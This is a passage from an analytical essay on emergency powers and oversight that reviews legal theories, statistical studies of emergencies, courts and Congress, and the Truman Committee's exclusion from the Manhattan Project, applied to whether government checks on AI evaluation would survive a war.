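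Ackerman recognizes that an executive that needs its opponents' votes has a stronger motive to hide embarrassing facts. He would therefore give opposition parties most seats on the oversight committees, which would get complete and immediate access to documents and decide how much to pass on. When the emergency ended, an inquest with an opposition majority would report publicly within a year. Ackerman prefers these checks to a strict constitutional definition of "emergency", because "lawyers are cheap" and can stretch a definition to fit.

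South Africa's constitution has a simpler version that requires 60% for later extensions. At the time, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats in parliament, so it could reach 60% alone but not 70%. Ackerman also admits that the design suits occasional terrorist attacks and would not survive years of continuous violence. It therefore would not work in a long war.

Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objected on principle to Ackerman's allowing the government to detain people without individual suspicion. Ackerman's answer is that the rising majorities keep detention short and that the state must fully compensate innocent detainees. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, likewise opposed the fashion for talk of leaving the Constitution behind in an emergency. Ferejohn and Pasquino's observation points to a more practical difficulty. Rising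 majorities restrain only powers that require a declared emergency, and the Defense Production Act does not require one.

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus puts more trust in judges. *The Constitution of Law* (2006) starts from the premise that a government that claims to act through law must justify its actions to the people it affects. A "black hole", where no law applies, plainly fails that standard. A "grey hole" offers a hearing or review so limited that officials can do as they like, and Dyzenhaus considers this worse because it makes unchecked power look lawful. An AI evaluation that continues in form only would be a grey hole. Dyzenhaus's remedy is to design procedures that let judges review government action effectively, such as giving security-cleared lawyers access to secret evidence.

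Vermeule replied that black and grey holes are unavoidable, because administrative law contains military exemptions and elastic words such as "reasonable", which judges apply more loosely under pressure. Such words do allow this, but special procedures might affect how strictly judges apply them.

### Breaking the law and answering for it

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, proposes keeping the ordinary rules intact and letting officials break them openly in extreme cases. The main premises are that governments facing a grave danger will do what they think necessary, whatever the law says, and that measures legalized for an emergency gradually become part of ordinary law. Gross therefore considers it safer for officials to break a rule, admit it and ask the public to judge them than for lawmakers to add an exception to the rule.

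Gross's example is a prisoner who has hidden a bomb in a shopping mall. Gross would keep the ban on torture absolute, while expecting the police to break it in such a case. They would then have to say openly what they did. The public could prosecute them or force them out, or it could approve through an indemnity law or an election. Officials cannot know in advance which will happen, and the uncertainty should make them hesitate. Even if the public approves, the victim might still be able to claim compensation. This division of roles has a precedent in *The Apollon* (1824). Justice Joseph Story accepted that an executive might take summary measures in a sudden emergency and that the legislature might then indemnify the officials, but he held that a court could ask only whether they had broken the law.

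Ackerman objects that once officials treat lawbreaking as a virtue, they may stir up fear to get more of it approved. Gross replies that officials in a settled democracy feel uneasy about acting illegally, and having to give reasons later makes them more cautious. Neither answer deals with secrecy. Gross expects the police in the bomb case to deny the torture or call it legal, and an official who deploys an untested AI model on a classified network has even less reason to confess. Gross's theory works only if somebody can establish what happened, so it can't replace oversight.

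### Whether emergency powers recede afterwards

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew by a ratchet effect. In a crisis, the public demands action and the government expands. Officials hide part of the cost, for instance by conscripting soldiers instead of paying what volunteers would ask. Afterwards government shrinks, but not to its earlier size, because agencies and their clients defend what they have gained, courts have approved new powers, and people have got used to them. Government is therefore larger at the start of the next crisis than it was at the start of the last.

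Gross gives examples from several countries, including the growth of cabinet power in Britain during and after the First World War. In 1974 a US Senate committee found nearly 470 emergency provisions still in force after four decades of almost continuous emergency. Bradley (2013) describes the legal worry that precedents from an emergency may distort the law in normal times.

Posner and Vermeule reply that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism that lets powers rise but stops them from falling. They think changes in technology and population better explain the growth of the executive, and they point out that individual rights have also expanded. They also question why rational people would agree to emergency measures if they could foresee being stuck with them. Their first objection is too strong, because Higgs does offer mechanisms, but a ratchet is hard to distinguish from a trend that was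 already under way.

Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain power in emergencies but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. Posner and Vermeule (2004) similarly suggest that mainstream support for tougher security that moderately reduces liberty may come from people simply reassessing the tradeoff. Distinguishing these explanations from a ratchet requires looking at what happens after the danger passes, when a reassessment should reverse but a ratchet should keep the expanded powers in place.

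### The case that crises create oversight

After disasters, governments also build institutions, some of which serve as checks. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House. They argue that the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and that rapid progress on international rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. A serious AI failure could briefly weaken the vetoes that usually block agreement. They don't want a crisis, but they want governments to have draft agreements and technical institutions ready for one.

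Chatham House compares three crises. After the 2008 financial crash, governments created the Financial Stability Board and tightened bank rules. They moved quickly because the major economies faced the same kind of damage and already had central banks, finance ministries and the G20. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its handling of cyber crises afterwards, but little changed internationally. Covid-19 did far more harm but led to few lasting international arrangements, because governments blamed one another and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

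Three cases show that crises sometimes create governance, but not how often. More governance also does not necessarily mean more oversight, because the concentrated authority that lets officials set up a regulator in a week can let them waive a safety test just as fast. Chatham House recognises this danger and wants emergency powers over AI to have defined triggers and judicial limits.

The paper's theory also fits war poorly. It predicts durable reform when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally, but a war divides them into enemies with reasons to hide what their AI systems do. A government might still create domestic checks on its own war effort. The short-lived American requirement to report AI safety tests suggests that this is possible, but also that a ratchet does not preserve every check.

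### When a check is worth the delay

Posner and Vermeule stress what delay costs, and Holmes stresses what haste costs. A small model shows how the two interact. Suppose an evaluation would certainly find a serious fault if there was one, and officials would then fix it. The check pays if

**chance of a fault × loss from the fault > days of delay × cost per day.**

All the numbers below are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

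| Case | Expected loss avoided | Cost of delay | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | 10 days × 1 = 10 | Yes |
| War | 6% × 3,000 = 180 | 10 days × 10 = 100 | Yes |
| War, with costlier delay | 6% × 3,000 = 180 | 10 days × 30 = 300 | No |
| The same war, with a shorter check | 6% × 3,000 = 180 | 5 days × 30 = 150 | Yes |

In the first wartime case, each day of delay does ten times as much harm as in peacetime, but the check is still worthwhile because hurried engineers make more mistakes, and a mistake does more damage when soldiers depend on the system. The greater harm from delay in war is therefore not enough reason to skip the check. If each day of delay does 30 units of harm, officials should skip the ten-day check, but any check shorter than six days would still be worthwhile. This is the basic argument for fast-track reviews.

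However, the shorter check has to be nearly as good as the long one. It must find more than five-sixths of the faults to justify a delay that causes a loss of 150. Testers might manage that if they can run the most revealing tests first, but a test of how a model behaves over a long operation may be impossible to shorten.

The model leaves out false alarms, which add delay and prevent nothing. It assumes that deployment must wait for the check, although officials could sometimes deploy a system in a limited role while testing continues. It also omits the possibility that developers may build more carefully if they expect an inspection, and the risk that one waiver makes the next one easier. Its largest omission is that the ministry that wants the system also estimates the harm from each day's delay, often using secret information, while an evaluator may know only the chance of a fault. Posner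 and Vermeule would trust the ministry's estimate, while Ackerman would show it to the opposition.

### What each position predicts

Several of these theories could be partly true, since courts might defer during a war while legislators create a new watchdog. But the theories imply different patterns in the historical record, and researchers have tested some of them statistically.

| Position | What should happen | What would count against it |
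|---|---|---|
| Law cannot bind in an exception | Leaders override any check they see as an obstacle, whatever its legal footing | Leaders obey unwelcome rulings or deadlines while the danger lasts |
| Judges should defer | Courts side with the government during the crisis, and closer review would not have improved its decisions | Reviewers catch serious errors at an acceptable cost in time |
| Politics restrains, law does not | Checks hold when voters and opponents are informed and hostile, even with weak legal backing | Legally protected checks hold against a popular government |
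| Limits can be designed in | Emergencies end sooner, and overseers last longer, where others control renewal and appointments | Governments evade such rules as easily as weaker ones |
| Judges can preserve legality with suitable procedures | Courts with access to secret evidence change some decisions | Review continues but almost never alters an outcome |
| Officials can break the law openly and answer for it | Officials admit what they did and face a real public judgement | They conceal it, or legislatures excuse everyone in advance |
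| Powers ratchet upwards | Powers fall after the crisis but stay above their earlier path | Powers return to that path once the threat fades |
| Crises create oversight | New checks follow visible failures, mainly where capable institutions already exist | Failures bring new powers but no new checks, or checks that vanish as attention moves on |

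## What statistical studies show about courts, legislatures and democracies in emergencies

Researchers have tested several of these predictions by counting democracies that declined, rights cases that individuals won, votes in Congress and days of committee hearings. The results mostly suggest that checks weaken moderately in emergencies, though the amount varies widely from one emergency to another. The main doubt is whether emergencies cause the weakening or happen more often where checks are already weak.

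### How constitutions set up emergency powers

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have done much of the research comparing countries. For *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of their 2024 book *State of Emergency*, they coded 351 current and former constitutions. Their index of emergency powers combines six features and runs from 0 (tightest limits) to 1 (no effective limits). Three features determine how easily a government can start an emergency: who declares it, who must approve it and which events justify it. The other three cover the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, censoring the media or seizing property.

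About 90% of countries now have emergency provisions in their constitutions, and at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. Democracies and autocracies have the same average score on the index, 0.31, so the text of a constitution is a poor guide to whether a government will respect it.

| Rule in the constitution | Earlier share | Share in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The head of state may declare an emergency | 59% (1950) | 81% |
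| Another body must approve the declaration | 44% (1950) | 56% |
| The emergency has a time limit, and the legislature must approve extensions | 19% (1979) | 36% |
| The government may not dissolve the legislature during an emergency | 4% (1979) | 15% |

Drafters of constitutions have made it easier for one person to declare an emergency, while giving legislatures somewhat more say over how long it lasts. But most constitutions still lack the time limits that Ackerman and others consider essential.

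The index gives all six features equal weight, which is a guess about their importance. It also leaves out ordinary statutes, including the Defense Production Act and Britain's Civil Contingencies Act. This gap is serious because *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions were more likely to declare emergencies. Those governments usually relied on statutes.

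### Whether emergencies damage democracy

The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), they estimated that a democracy was 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. They raised the estimate to 75% in *Autocratization by Decree* (2020). Both versions cover the same number of countries and the same years, so the estimate probably depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the analysis.

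*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) describes the first version of the researchers' analysis. They identified 54 substantial declines or breakdowns in democracy using ratings from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that surveys more than 3,000 country experts. They then compared these with records of declared emergencies, allowing for differences in economic development, inequality and other factors. When a decline coincided with an emergency, democracy eventually collapsed in 86% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without the equivalent for declines that had no emergency.

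A 75% increase in risk can sound larger than it is. If a democracy has a 4% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, an emergency would raise the chance to 7% (4% × 1.75). If the emergency lasted five years, the chance of a decline over that period would be about 30%, compared with 18% without an emergency.

The 4% is an assumption, and the real figure varies by period. *How democracies prevail* (2021), a study of democratic decline since 1900, found that democracies had generally been good at avoiding declines but became much worse at it after the Cold War.

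### The selection problem

Governments don't declare emergencies at random. Fragile democracies may have more riots and attempted coups, and their leaders may meet less resistance when they claim extra powers. If so, democracies under emergency rule will decline more often than others even if emergency rule does no damage.

This selection problem could in principle produce all of Lührmann and Rooney's result. Suppose fragile democracies have a 10% yearly risk of decline and sound ones have a 2% risk, with or without an emergency. If five in eight of the democracies under emergency rule are fragile, their average risk is 7%. If only one in four of the others is fragile, their average risk is 4%. The risk under emergency rule is again 75% higher, but in this example ending the emergencies would not lower any democracy's risk of decline.

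There is good evidence of some selection. Bjørnskov and Voigt's 2018 study found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency over political turmoil if the country was also in an economic crisis. Lührmann and Rooney recognised the problem in the first version of their paper, where they described emergencies as a possible symptom of a sick democracy as well as something that could make it worse. They adjusted for wealth and inequality, which removes part of the problem but not the effect of unmeasured factors, such as a leader's plan to dismantle the courts.

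A better test is to look at emergencies whose causes have little to do with politics, such as earthquakes. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions*, a conference paper on established democracies from 1973 to 2018, found no link between emergencies after natural disasters and democratic decline, but it did find one for emergencies over domestic events that people caused. This suggests that emergency powers alone don't usually erode an established democracy. However, disaster emergencies may be shorter or give governments fewer powers, and a government still chooses whether to declare one.

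Peltz also found less abuse where the high court was independent, opposition parties could investigate the government, and the emergency rules were designed in certain ways. This finding supports the theorists who want to build limits into emergency powers. But strong courts and oppositions are also signs of a healthy democracy, so selection could explain some of this result too.

The United States is also less clearly in the safer group than it was. In 2019 Lührmann and Rooney called American democracy much more robust than Turkey's. But in its latest annual assessment, which covers events through 2025, V-Dem lowered the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy, according to Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels*. It was the first time in more than 50 years that the country was not rated a liberal democracy.

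Natural disasters look less harmless in a wider group of countries. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that basic human rights suffered more after disasters where governments could declare emergencies more easily. More people also died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, even after the researchers accounted for the type of disaster and the number of people affected. They think governments probably used disasters as a pretext to gain power. That would explain the loss of rights better than it explains the deaths, which might also reflect poor public services that weren't measured. Their results can be consistent with Peltz's, since a government can violate rights without democracy as a whole declining.

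Terrorism makes cause and effect even harder to separate. In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found substantially more government repression after an emergency was declared. Countries already under an emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks. Emergency rule may have failed to prevent attacks or even provoked them, but governments may also have kept emergencies going because they correctly expected more attacks.

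Another approach is to find an "instrument", something that affects the strength of emergency powers and affects the outcome only through that strength. Rooney's doctoral dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, examined 147 constitutions and used their specificity as an instrument. This method deals with selection only if countries with more specific constitutions don't differ from the rest in other important ways. The dissertation studied international conflict, so it can't confirm the estimate about democratic decline.

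The choice of cases can also introduce selection bias. In March 2026 the Israel Democracy Institute published a comparison of five countries, all of which had become less democratic. The comparison is useful for seeing how leaders bring about such a decline. India's government, for example, combined formal emergency powers in some states with a stream of presidential orders that amounted to undeclared rule by decree. But because the study covers only countries that declined, it cannot show how often emergencies end harmlessly.

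Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, examined how quickly rights and institutions recovered after 850 emergencies. A fair share of countries returned to their earlier levels very quickly. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, and some countries may never have recovered. The idea of a ratchet, in which changes made during an emergency outlast it, therefore fits some countries much better than others.

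### What the pandemic changed

Covid-19 allowed an unusually good comparison of countries because it reached nearly all of them at about the same time. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, tracked emergency declarations day by day and counted 99 governments that had made one by 10 May 2020. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency if their constitutions gave them more additional powers for doing so. They were less likely to declare one if the country had stronger rule of law or a freer press, which is direct evidence of selection.

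Bjørnskov and Voigt estimate that more infections made a declaration more likely, so their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant to these decisions is too strong. Governments may well have wanted both to control the disease and to gain power.

The same study found that governments that could already rule by decree were less likely to declare an emergency, so any count of declarations will miss some uses of emergency power. Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees without a declaration, and India's government imposed a national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. Such a count would classify both countries as having no emergency. It could also miss an American president's use of the Defense Production Act.

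The researchers also looked for harm to the press, an informal check on government. They found 132 events such as arrests of journalists, bans on reporting and new laws against "fake news". Governments that had declared emergencies were no more likely to take such steps than those that had not. This is mildly reassuring, but the data cover only the first months of the pandemic.

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) judged 115 of 853 emergencies declared before the pandemic unlawful, or about one in seven. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, violated the constitution during it or let it run too long. Autocracies broke the law more often than democracies. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found the opposite for the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely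 in democracies and better rule of law raised the risk.

One possible explanation is that democracies with strong legal systems have more rules to break and more people able to notice violations. The earlier study offers some support for this, since emergencies were more often unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. But the pandemic study also found more unlawful behaviour under permissive emergency provisions, which is harder to explain this way. Whatever the reason, a good record on the rule of law did not ensure that governments followed their own constitutions in emergencies.

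### The US Supreme Court in wartime

Lawyers have long believed, mostly because of famous cases, that the US Supreme Court protects rights less in wartime. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), for example, it upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from parts of the Pacific coast. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) reports the first large statistical test of this belief. The test covered all 3,344 civil rights and liberties cases that the Court decided on the merits between its 1941 and 2001 terms, 23% of them during a war (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, a shorter account).

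Simply comparing wartime with peacetime would mislead. In parts of the 1960s, people who claimed a violation of their rights won around 80% of their cases, so the Vietnam War could appear to have made the Court more protective. The researchers therefore used matching. For each case that the Court heard during a war, software looked for peacetime cases that were as similar as possible in how liberal the Court was, how the lower court had ruled, whether the case had national importance and when the Court decided it. The researchers treated any remaining difference in results as the effect of war.

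During wartime, people claiming a right were about ten percentage points less likely to win cases unconnected to the war. That would lower their average win rate from about 49% to 39%. The effect appeared in free speech, race discrimination and sex discrimination cases. It was consistent during the Second World War and small during Vietnam.

The researchers found no such effect in the 62 cases that arose from a war. They suggest this is because the justices in those cases ask whether Congress authorised the president's action, rather than weighing rights against security. The Court's 2026 tariff ruling, which depended on what an emergency statute allowed, resembles that approach. An AI company fighting a wartime order might do better to argue that the statute doesn't authorise the order than that the order violates its rights. An AI researcher with a free speech case unrelated to the war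 might be more exposed to the ten-point fall.

The result for war-related cases is much weaker evidence than the ten-point estimate. Even if the 62 cases were split evenly between wartime and peacetime, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a ten-point effect. The study also compared war-related cases that the Court decided during a war with those it decided afterwards, so it would show no difference if the justices deferred to the government equally in both periods.

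Matching is also limited because researchers can match cases only on what they have measured. The justices choose most of their cases and may choose differently in wartime, and lawyers may hold back strong claims until peace returns. The Court's wartime shift may not last long, at least when the crisis is a sudden attack. Levey (2013) found that the Court became more conservative in civil liberties and criminal appeals after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but only in its 2001 and 2002 terms.

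### Votes in Congress

Howell, Jackman and Rogowski argue in *The Wartime President* that members of Congress usually judge a bill partly by what it does for their own districts, and that war makes them give more weight to its effects on the whole country, which moves them closer to the president's view. To test ideas like this, political scientists use members' recorded votes to place them on a scale from liberal to conservative, then check whether they move towards the president when a war begins.

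The Second World War and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq substantially increased presidents' influence over Congress, while Korea and Vietnam had little effect. The influence extended to domestic policy, so a wartime president might persuade Congress to weaken a reporting duty for AI companies even if the duty had little to do with the fighting. But Howell and Rogowski (2013), in *During wartime, Congress is more willing to defer to the president*, found that this cooperation faded as wars ended, which is evidence against a permanent shift in voting toward the president.

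The main weakness of this evidence is that there have been so few major wars. Presidents may also send Congress different bills in wartime, so members can appear to have changed their minds when they are voting on different questions. A later LSE article, *Wars can strengthen U.S. presidents' policy gains* (2017), offers a reason why wars differ in their effects. A war can raise a president's approval and chances in court, but rising casualties can reduce that approval, so the president's bargaining power depends on how prominent and severe the war is.

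### Investigations and divided government

Congress can also check a president by holding hearings. In *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler (2014) compared more than 3,500 investigative hearings with presidents' approval ratings between 1953 and 2006. They estimated that 20 more days of hearings reduced approval by about 2.5%, a small effect but similar in size to that of a large fall in consumer confidence. Hearings might have followed unpopularity instead of causing it, so they also ran a survey experiment, which supported their result.

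For their later book of the same name, Kriner and Schickler gathered records of nearly 13,000 days of hearings from 1898 to 2014. They argue that investigations can put significant pressure on presidents and change policy. Their argument gives some support to Posner and Vermeule's view that politics can restrain a president, but the restraint they describe depends on a committee choosing to investigate.

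Party control strongly affects whether Congress investigates. Reynolds and Gode (2020), in *Tracking Oversight in the House in the 116th*, review research showing that investigations are more common under divided government, when the president's opponents control at least one house of Congress. Lowande and Peck (2015) tested this using the Seventeenth Amendment, which introduced direct election of senators in 1913. Afterwards, the Senate became substantially more likely to investigate when the president was from the other party. Because the change came from a constitutional amendment, it is better evidence about party and electoral motives than a simple comparison of years.

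The effect of war on congressional investigations is easy to confuse with the effect of party control. The United States has fought six large wars since 1941, and four of them (the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq) began or escalated while the president's party controlled both houses. If Congress investigated less in those years, party loyalty alone could be the reason. A researcher could separate the two effects by comparing investigations of the same war under different party control. Iraq allows one such comparison, because Republicans controlled Congress until the end of 2006 and Democrats controlled it in 2007 and 2008, while President Bush remained in office. But the war had become less popular by the time control changed, which gave committees another reason to investigate.

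### The missing data on technical evaluators

These researchers all measured courts, legislatures, the press or the general health of democracy, and none measured what happens to technical evaluators or safety reviewers in an emergency. More basic data is also lacking, since Bjørnskov and Voigt knew of no dataset on how constitutions have changed who may monitor the legality of emergency measures.

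To fill the gap, a researcher would first need to list the review bodies that existed before each emergency, including those that governments later closed, because studying only the surviving bodies would make oversight look sturdier than it was. The researcher would then record whether each body kept its access, independence, ability to report and effect on decisions, and compare it with similar bodies in countries without an emergency. Dismissals and missing publications would be fairly easy to find, but loss of access would be much harder to detect because the government could classify both the AI model and the decision to keep evaluators away from it.

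AI testing institutes are too new and too few for a statistical study. Drug regulators and nuclear safety inspectors would supply more cases. But many of them have legal powers to demand information or stop unsafe activity, so their survival rate would probably overstate the chances of an AI institute that can examine a model only if the developer agrees.

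## Wartime science: the Truman Committee and the atomic bomb project

Where statistics are missing, archives document a few cases in great detail. The most useful comparison comes from the Second World War. The US Senate's Truman Committee investigated army camps and aircraft engines, which the public knew about. It also tried to investigate the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, part of the secret atomic bomb project. The committee had the same chairman and dealt with the same War Department officials in both cases, but got very different results.

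### The Truman Committee and open production

Harry Truman, then a little-known Democratic senator from Missouri, proposed the committee in February 1941. The country was still neutral, and Congress had just hurriedly voted more than $10.5 billion for defence. The Senate approved the committee unanimously on 1 March, with 16 of its 96 members present, and gave it $15,000. President Roosevelt preferred it to a rival plan for a House investigation under one of his critics. He expected the committee to be friendly, and it usually avoided blaming him.

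The Truman Committee started with the army's new camps, where waste was easy to prove. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*, construction at Indiantown Gap in Pennsylvania cost more than ten times the original estimate of $125,000. At Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri, contractors could not finish a railway in time to carry any of the building materials. The army changed how it awarded contracts. Thousands of people wrote to the committee about other problems, and its investigators followed up the most serious letters.

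When Congress declared war on Japan on 8 December 1941, critics in the White House and Congress called on the Senate to dissolve the Truman Committee. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, expected the committee to slow production. Robert Patterson, his under secretary, asked Roosevelt to press for its abolition, arguing that answering all its questions would "impair" the government's ability to respond quickly. The members replied on 10 December that in eight months they had found many things holding production back, and that they would keep watching.

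The committee survived partly because it rested on a Senate resolution, so the War Department could not close it without winning over senators who liked its work. Roosevelt also found it useful. In January 1942 Truman gave him an advance copy of a harsh report on the Office of Production Management, the agency running war production. Roosevelt abolished the office just before the report came out and replaced it with a War Production Board. Officials will tolerate an overseer more readily if they can fix the problems it finds before those problems embarrass them.

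All this happened while Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Congress usually investigates less when the president's party controls it, so the committee is an exception.

The committee faced a harder case at a Wright Aeronautical factory in Lockland, Ohio, which made aircraft engines for the army. When an army inspector objected to rough bearings, the answer was that "during war time we couldn't be too choosey". An army official testified about three engines on the loading dock, ready to ship. When workers took them apart, the engines were clearly unfit to install in an aeroplane. Employees said managers deliberately misplaced the paperwork that identified bad parts.

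Some army officials called it "insubordination" to write to elected officials about such things, a serious charge for an army inspector, whose superiors could act on it. The committee gave inspectors somewhere else to take their complaints. It published its findings in July 1943, and the following year a court martial convicted three officers of neglect of duty.

The committee's total savings are uncertain. The U.S. Senate Historical Office credits it with saving billions of dollars but gives no calculation. A range of $10 billion to $15 billion usually comes from biographies of Truman, but the padding that firms left out of their bills for fear of an inspection seems hard to measure. The best-attested figure is the $250 million that General Brehon Somervell later acknowledged the committee's work on the camps had saved. Somervell ran army construction and had accused the committee of political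 motives. Even his figure is nearly 700 times the committee's budget, which had grown to $360,000 after three years.

Critics complained that the Truman Committee avoided allegations of racial discrimination by military contractors and went easy on a senator who had accepted a swimming pool from one. In 1948 the Senate turned the committee into a permanent subcommittee, which Senator Joseph McCarthy later used to hunt for communists.

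### Truman and the Hanford site

In June 1943 the committee began asking about a large site near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building what became the Hanford Engineer Works. Stimson telephoned Truman on 17 June, in a call transcribed in Stoff's documentary history *Manhattan Project* (1991). He said that only two or three men in the world knew about the site, which was part of "a very important secret development". Truman gave way at once, telling him that "you won't have to say another word to me". He then explained that the committee had asked because machinery from an unused plant in Minneapolis was apparently going to Pasco, and his staff could not understand why.

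Stimson exaggerated how few people knew, since many scientists and officials understood the project's purpose by then. Truman did not question the claim. Nobody invoked a legal privilege or threatened to close the committee. The committee could summon witnesses and had the Senate's support, but Truman, its chairman, gave way on the word of a cabinet member. Judges who defer to the government on national security behave similarly.

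The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* adds that Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for the project, a condition missing from the printed part of the call. Its statement that Truman did not know the project existed until Roosevelt died in April 1945 is too strong, because in July 1943 he told a former Senate colleague that the Hanford plant was for a secret weapon that would cause a terrific explosion. Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, thinks this leak may have justified project officials' fear of talkative legislators.

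The committee later returned to the matter. Late in 1943 a Washington Post columnist announced that it was about to investigate a War Department project in Washington state costing half a billion dollars. The Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn before many people saw it. When Truman tried again in March 1944, Stimson refused and complained in his diary that Truman was a nuisance. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, recalled that the committee had once decided to visit the site and that "we declined to permit such a visit".

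Stimson and Patterson had failed to get rid of the committee in 1941. By 1943 they no longer needed to, because they could keep it out of Hanford while it continued its work elsewhere.

### Disguised budgets and divided knowledge

Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science agency, saw early that the budget could reveal the project. At the end of 1942 he told Roosevelt that building a bomb would cost about $400 million. He wrote that having to defend the request before an appropriations committee "would be ruinous to the essential secrecy", and asked for a fund that Roosevelt could spend at his own discretion. Roosevelt agreed to keep the request away from the committees, and the army paid for the early work with money Congress had voted for the army's engineers.

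Bush had two reasons for this. He feared that a committee might leak, and Wellerstein finds in other letters that he also feared legislators would dismiss the bomb as science fiction. He may well have been right about the legislators. But protecting a risky project from sceptical legislators is a different aim from hiding it from Germany. Wellerstein notes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that Germany probably could not have stopped the project even if it had known about it, whereas Congress could have by cutting its funding or forcing a public debate. The bomb eventually cost about $2 billion, five times Bush's estimate, and the Truman Committee existed to investigate such overruns.

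Compartmentalization, the rule that people learn only what their own task requires, kept overseers out as much as the disguised budgets did. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how the project applied it. Staff divided up blueprints so that nobody could learn much from one sheet, and plant managers split raw-material orders among several suppliers to conceal their use. Workers at one uranium plant received a plausible but misleading account of what they were making. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, applied the rule "to everyone", including members of Congress.

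Secrecy around the atomic bomb project removed the information that oversight depends on. At Lockland, an inspector could compare a bearing with its specification, but a worker who does not know what a plant makes will struggle to recognise that it is dangerous. Nor can an auditor easily work out a project's purpose from invoices that managers have deliberately scattered.

By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year, too much to hide without help from inside Congress. On 18 February, Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House leaders of both parties. Four senators heard a similar briefing in June. The seven legislators learned how much the project had cost so far, how much it would probably cost in total and how destructive the bomb was likely to be, and they promised their support.

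They then helped hide it. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson describes how $800 million went into a spending bill under the heading "expediting production". She searched the floor debate records and found nobody who questioned it. When Rayburn saw one of the seven talking guiltily to a reporter, he told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the project stayed secret.

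The seven were elected leaders from both parties, so Congress knew something about the project. But they had only a briefing from the people who wanted the money. Officials told at least one senator not to let even his staff know where he was going. Another, Elmer Thomas, had never heard of fission before the meeting. The seven had no engineer of their own to consult, and because they promised silence, they could not report anything that later went wrong.

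Albert Engel, a Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was not among the seven. He had heard stories of waste, and that a barrel of some new substance would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year. In February 1945 he threatened to attack the War Department's budget in public unless he learned more. Patterson met Engel and two colleagues, and told Engel that even dictating his letter to a stenographer had been indiscreet. Patterson also told them that he did not know what the project was, although he supervised one of the funds that paid for it and the project had already spent $1.2 billion. He advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

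In May 1945 Engel and four other members of his committee spent two days at the uranium plants in Tennessee, with Groves as their guide. They came home convinced that the army had spent the money well. Groves later wrote that they had asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson warns against taking his accounts at face value. Rayburn had helped choose the visitors. The visit also came too late to affect much, since the first bomb test was only two months away.

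The secrecy had benefits. The project's security staff found no German or Japanese spies. But the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) describes many leak investigations, and Soviet agents obtained technical information from laboratories in Berkeley, Chicago and Los Alamos. When Truman hinted at the new weapon to Stalin in July 1945, Stalin already knew more about it than nearly every member of Congress did.

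Truman's first full briefing on the atomic bomb as president, on 25 April 1945, lasted no more than 45 minutes. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* describes Groves's obvious relief that Truman, who had made his name by auditing defence spending, showed no concern about the cost.

### Safety inside the secret project

The project employed its own safety staff. From 1942 the radiologist Robert Stone led a health division at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, and Stafford Warren later headed the army's medical section. Their staff issued film badges to measure radiation, tested workers' blood and kept to a pre-war limit of 0.1 roentgen a day. That limit allowed 25 roentgens over 250 working days, about five times the annual dose that American rules now permit. Even so, it gave the health staff a definite number to cite to managers who were in a hurry.

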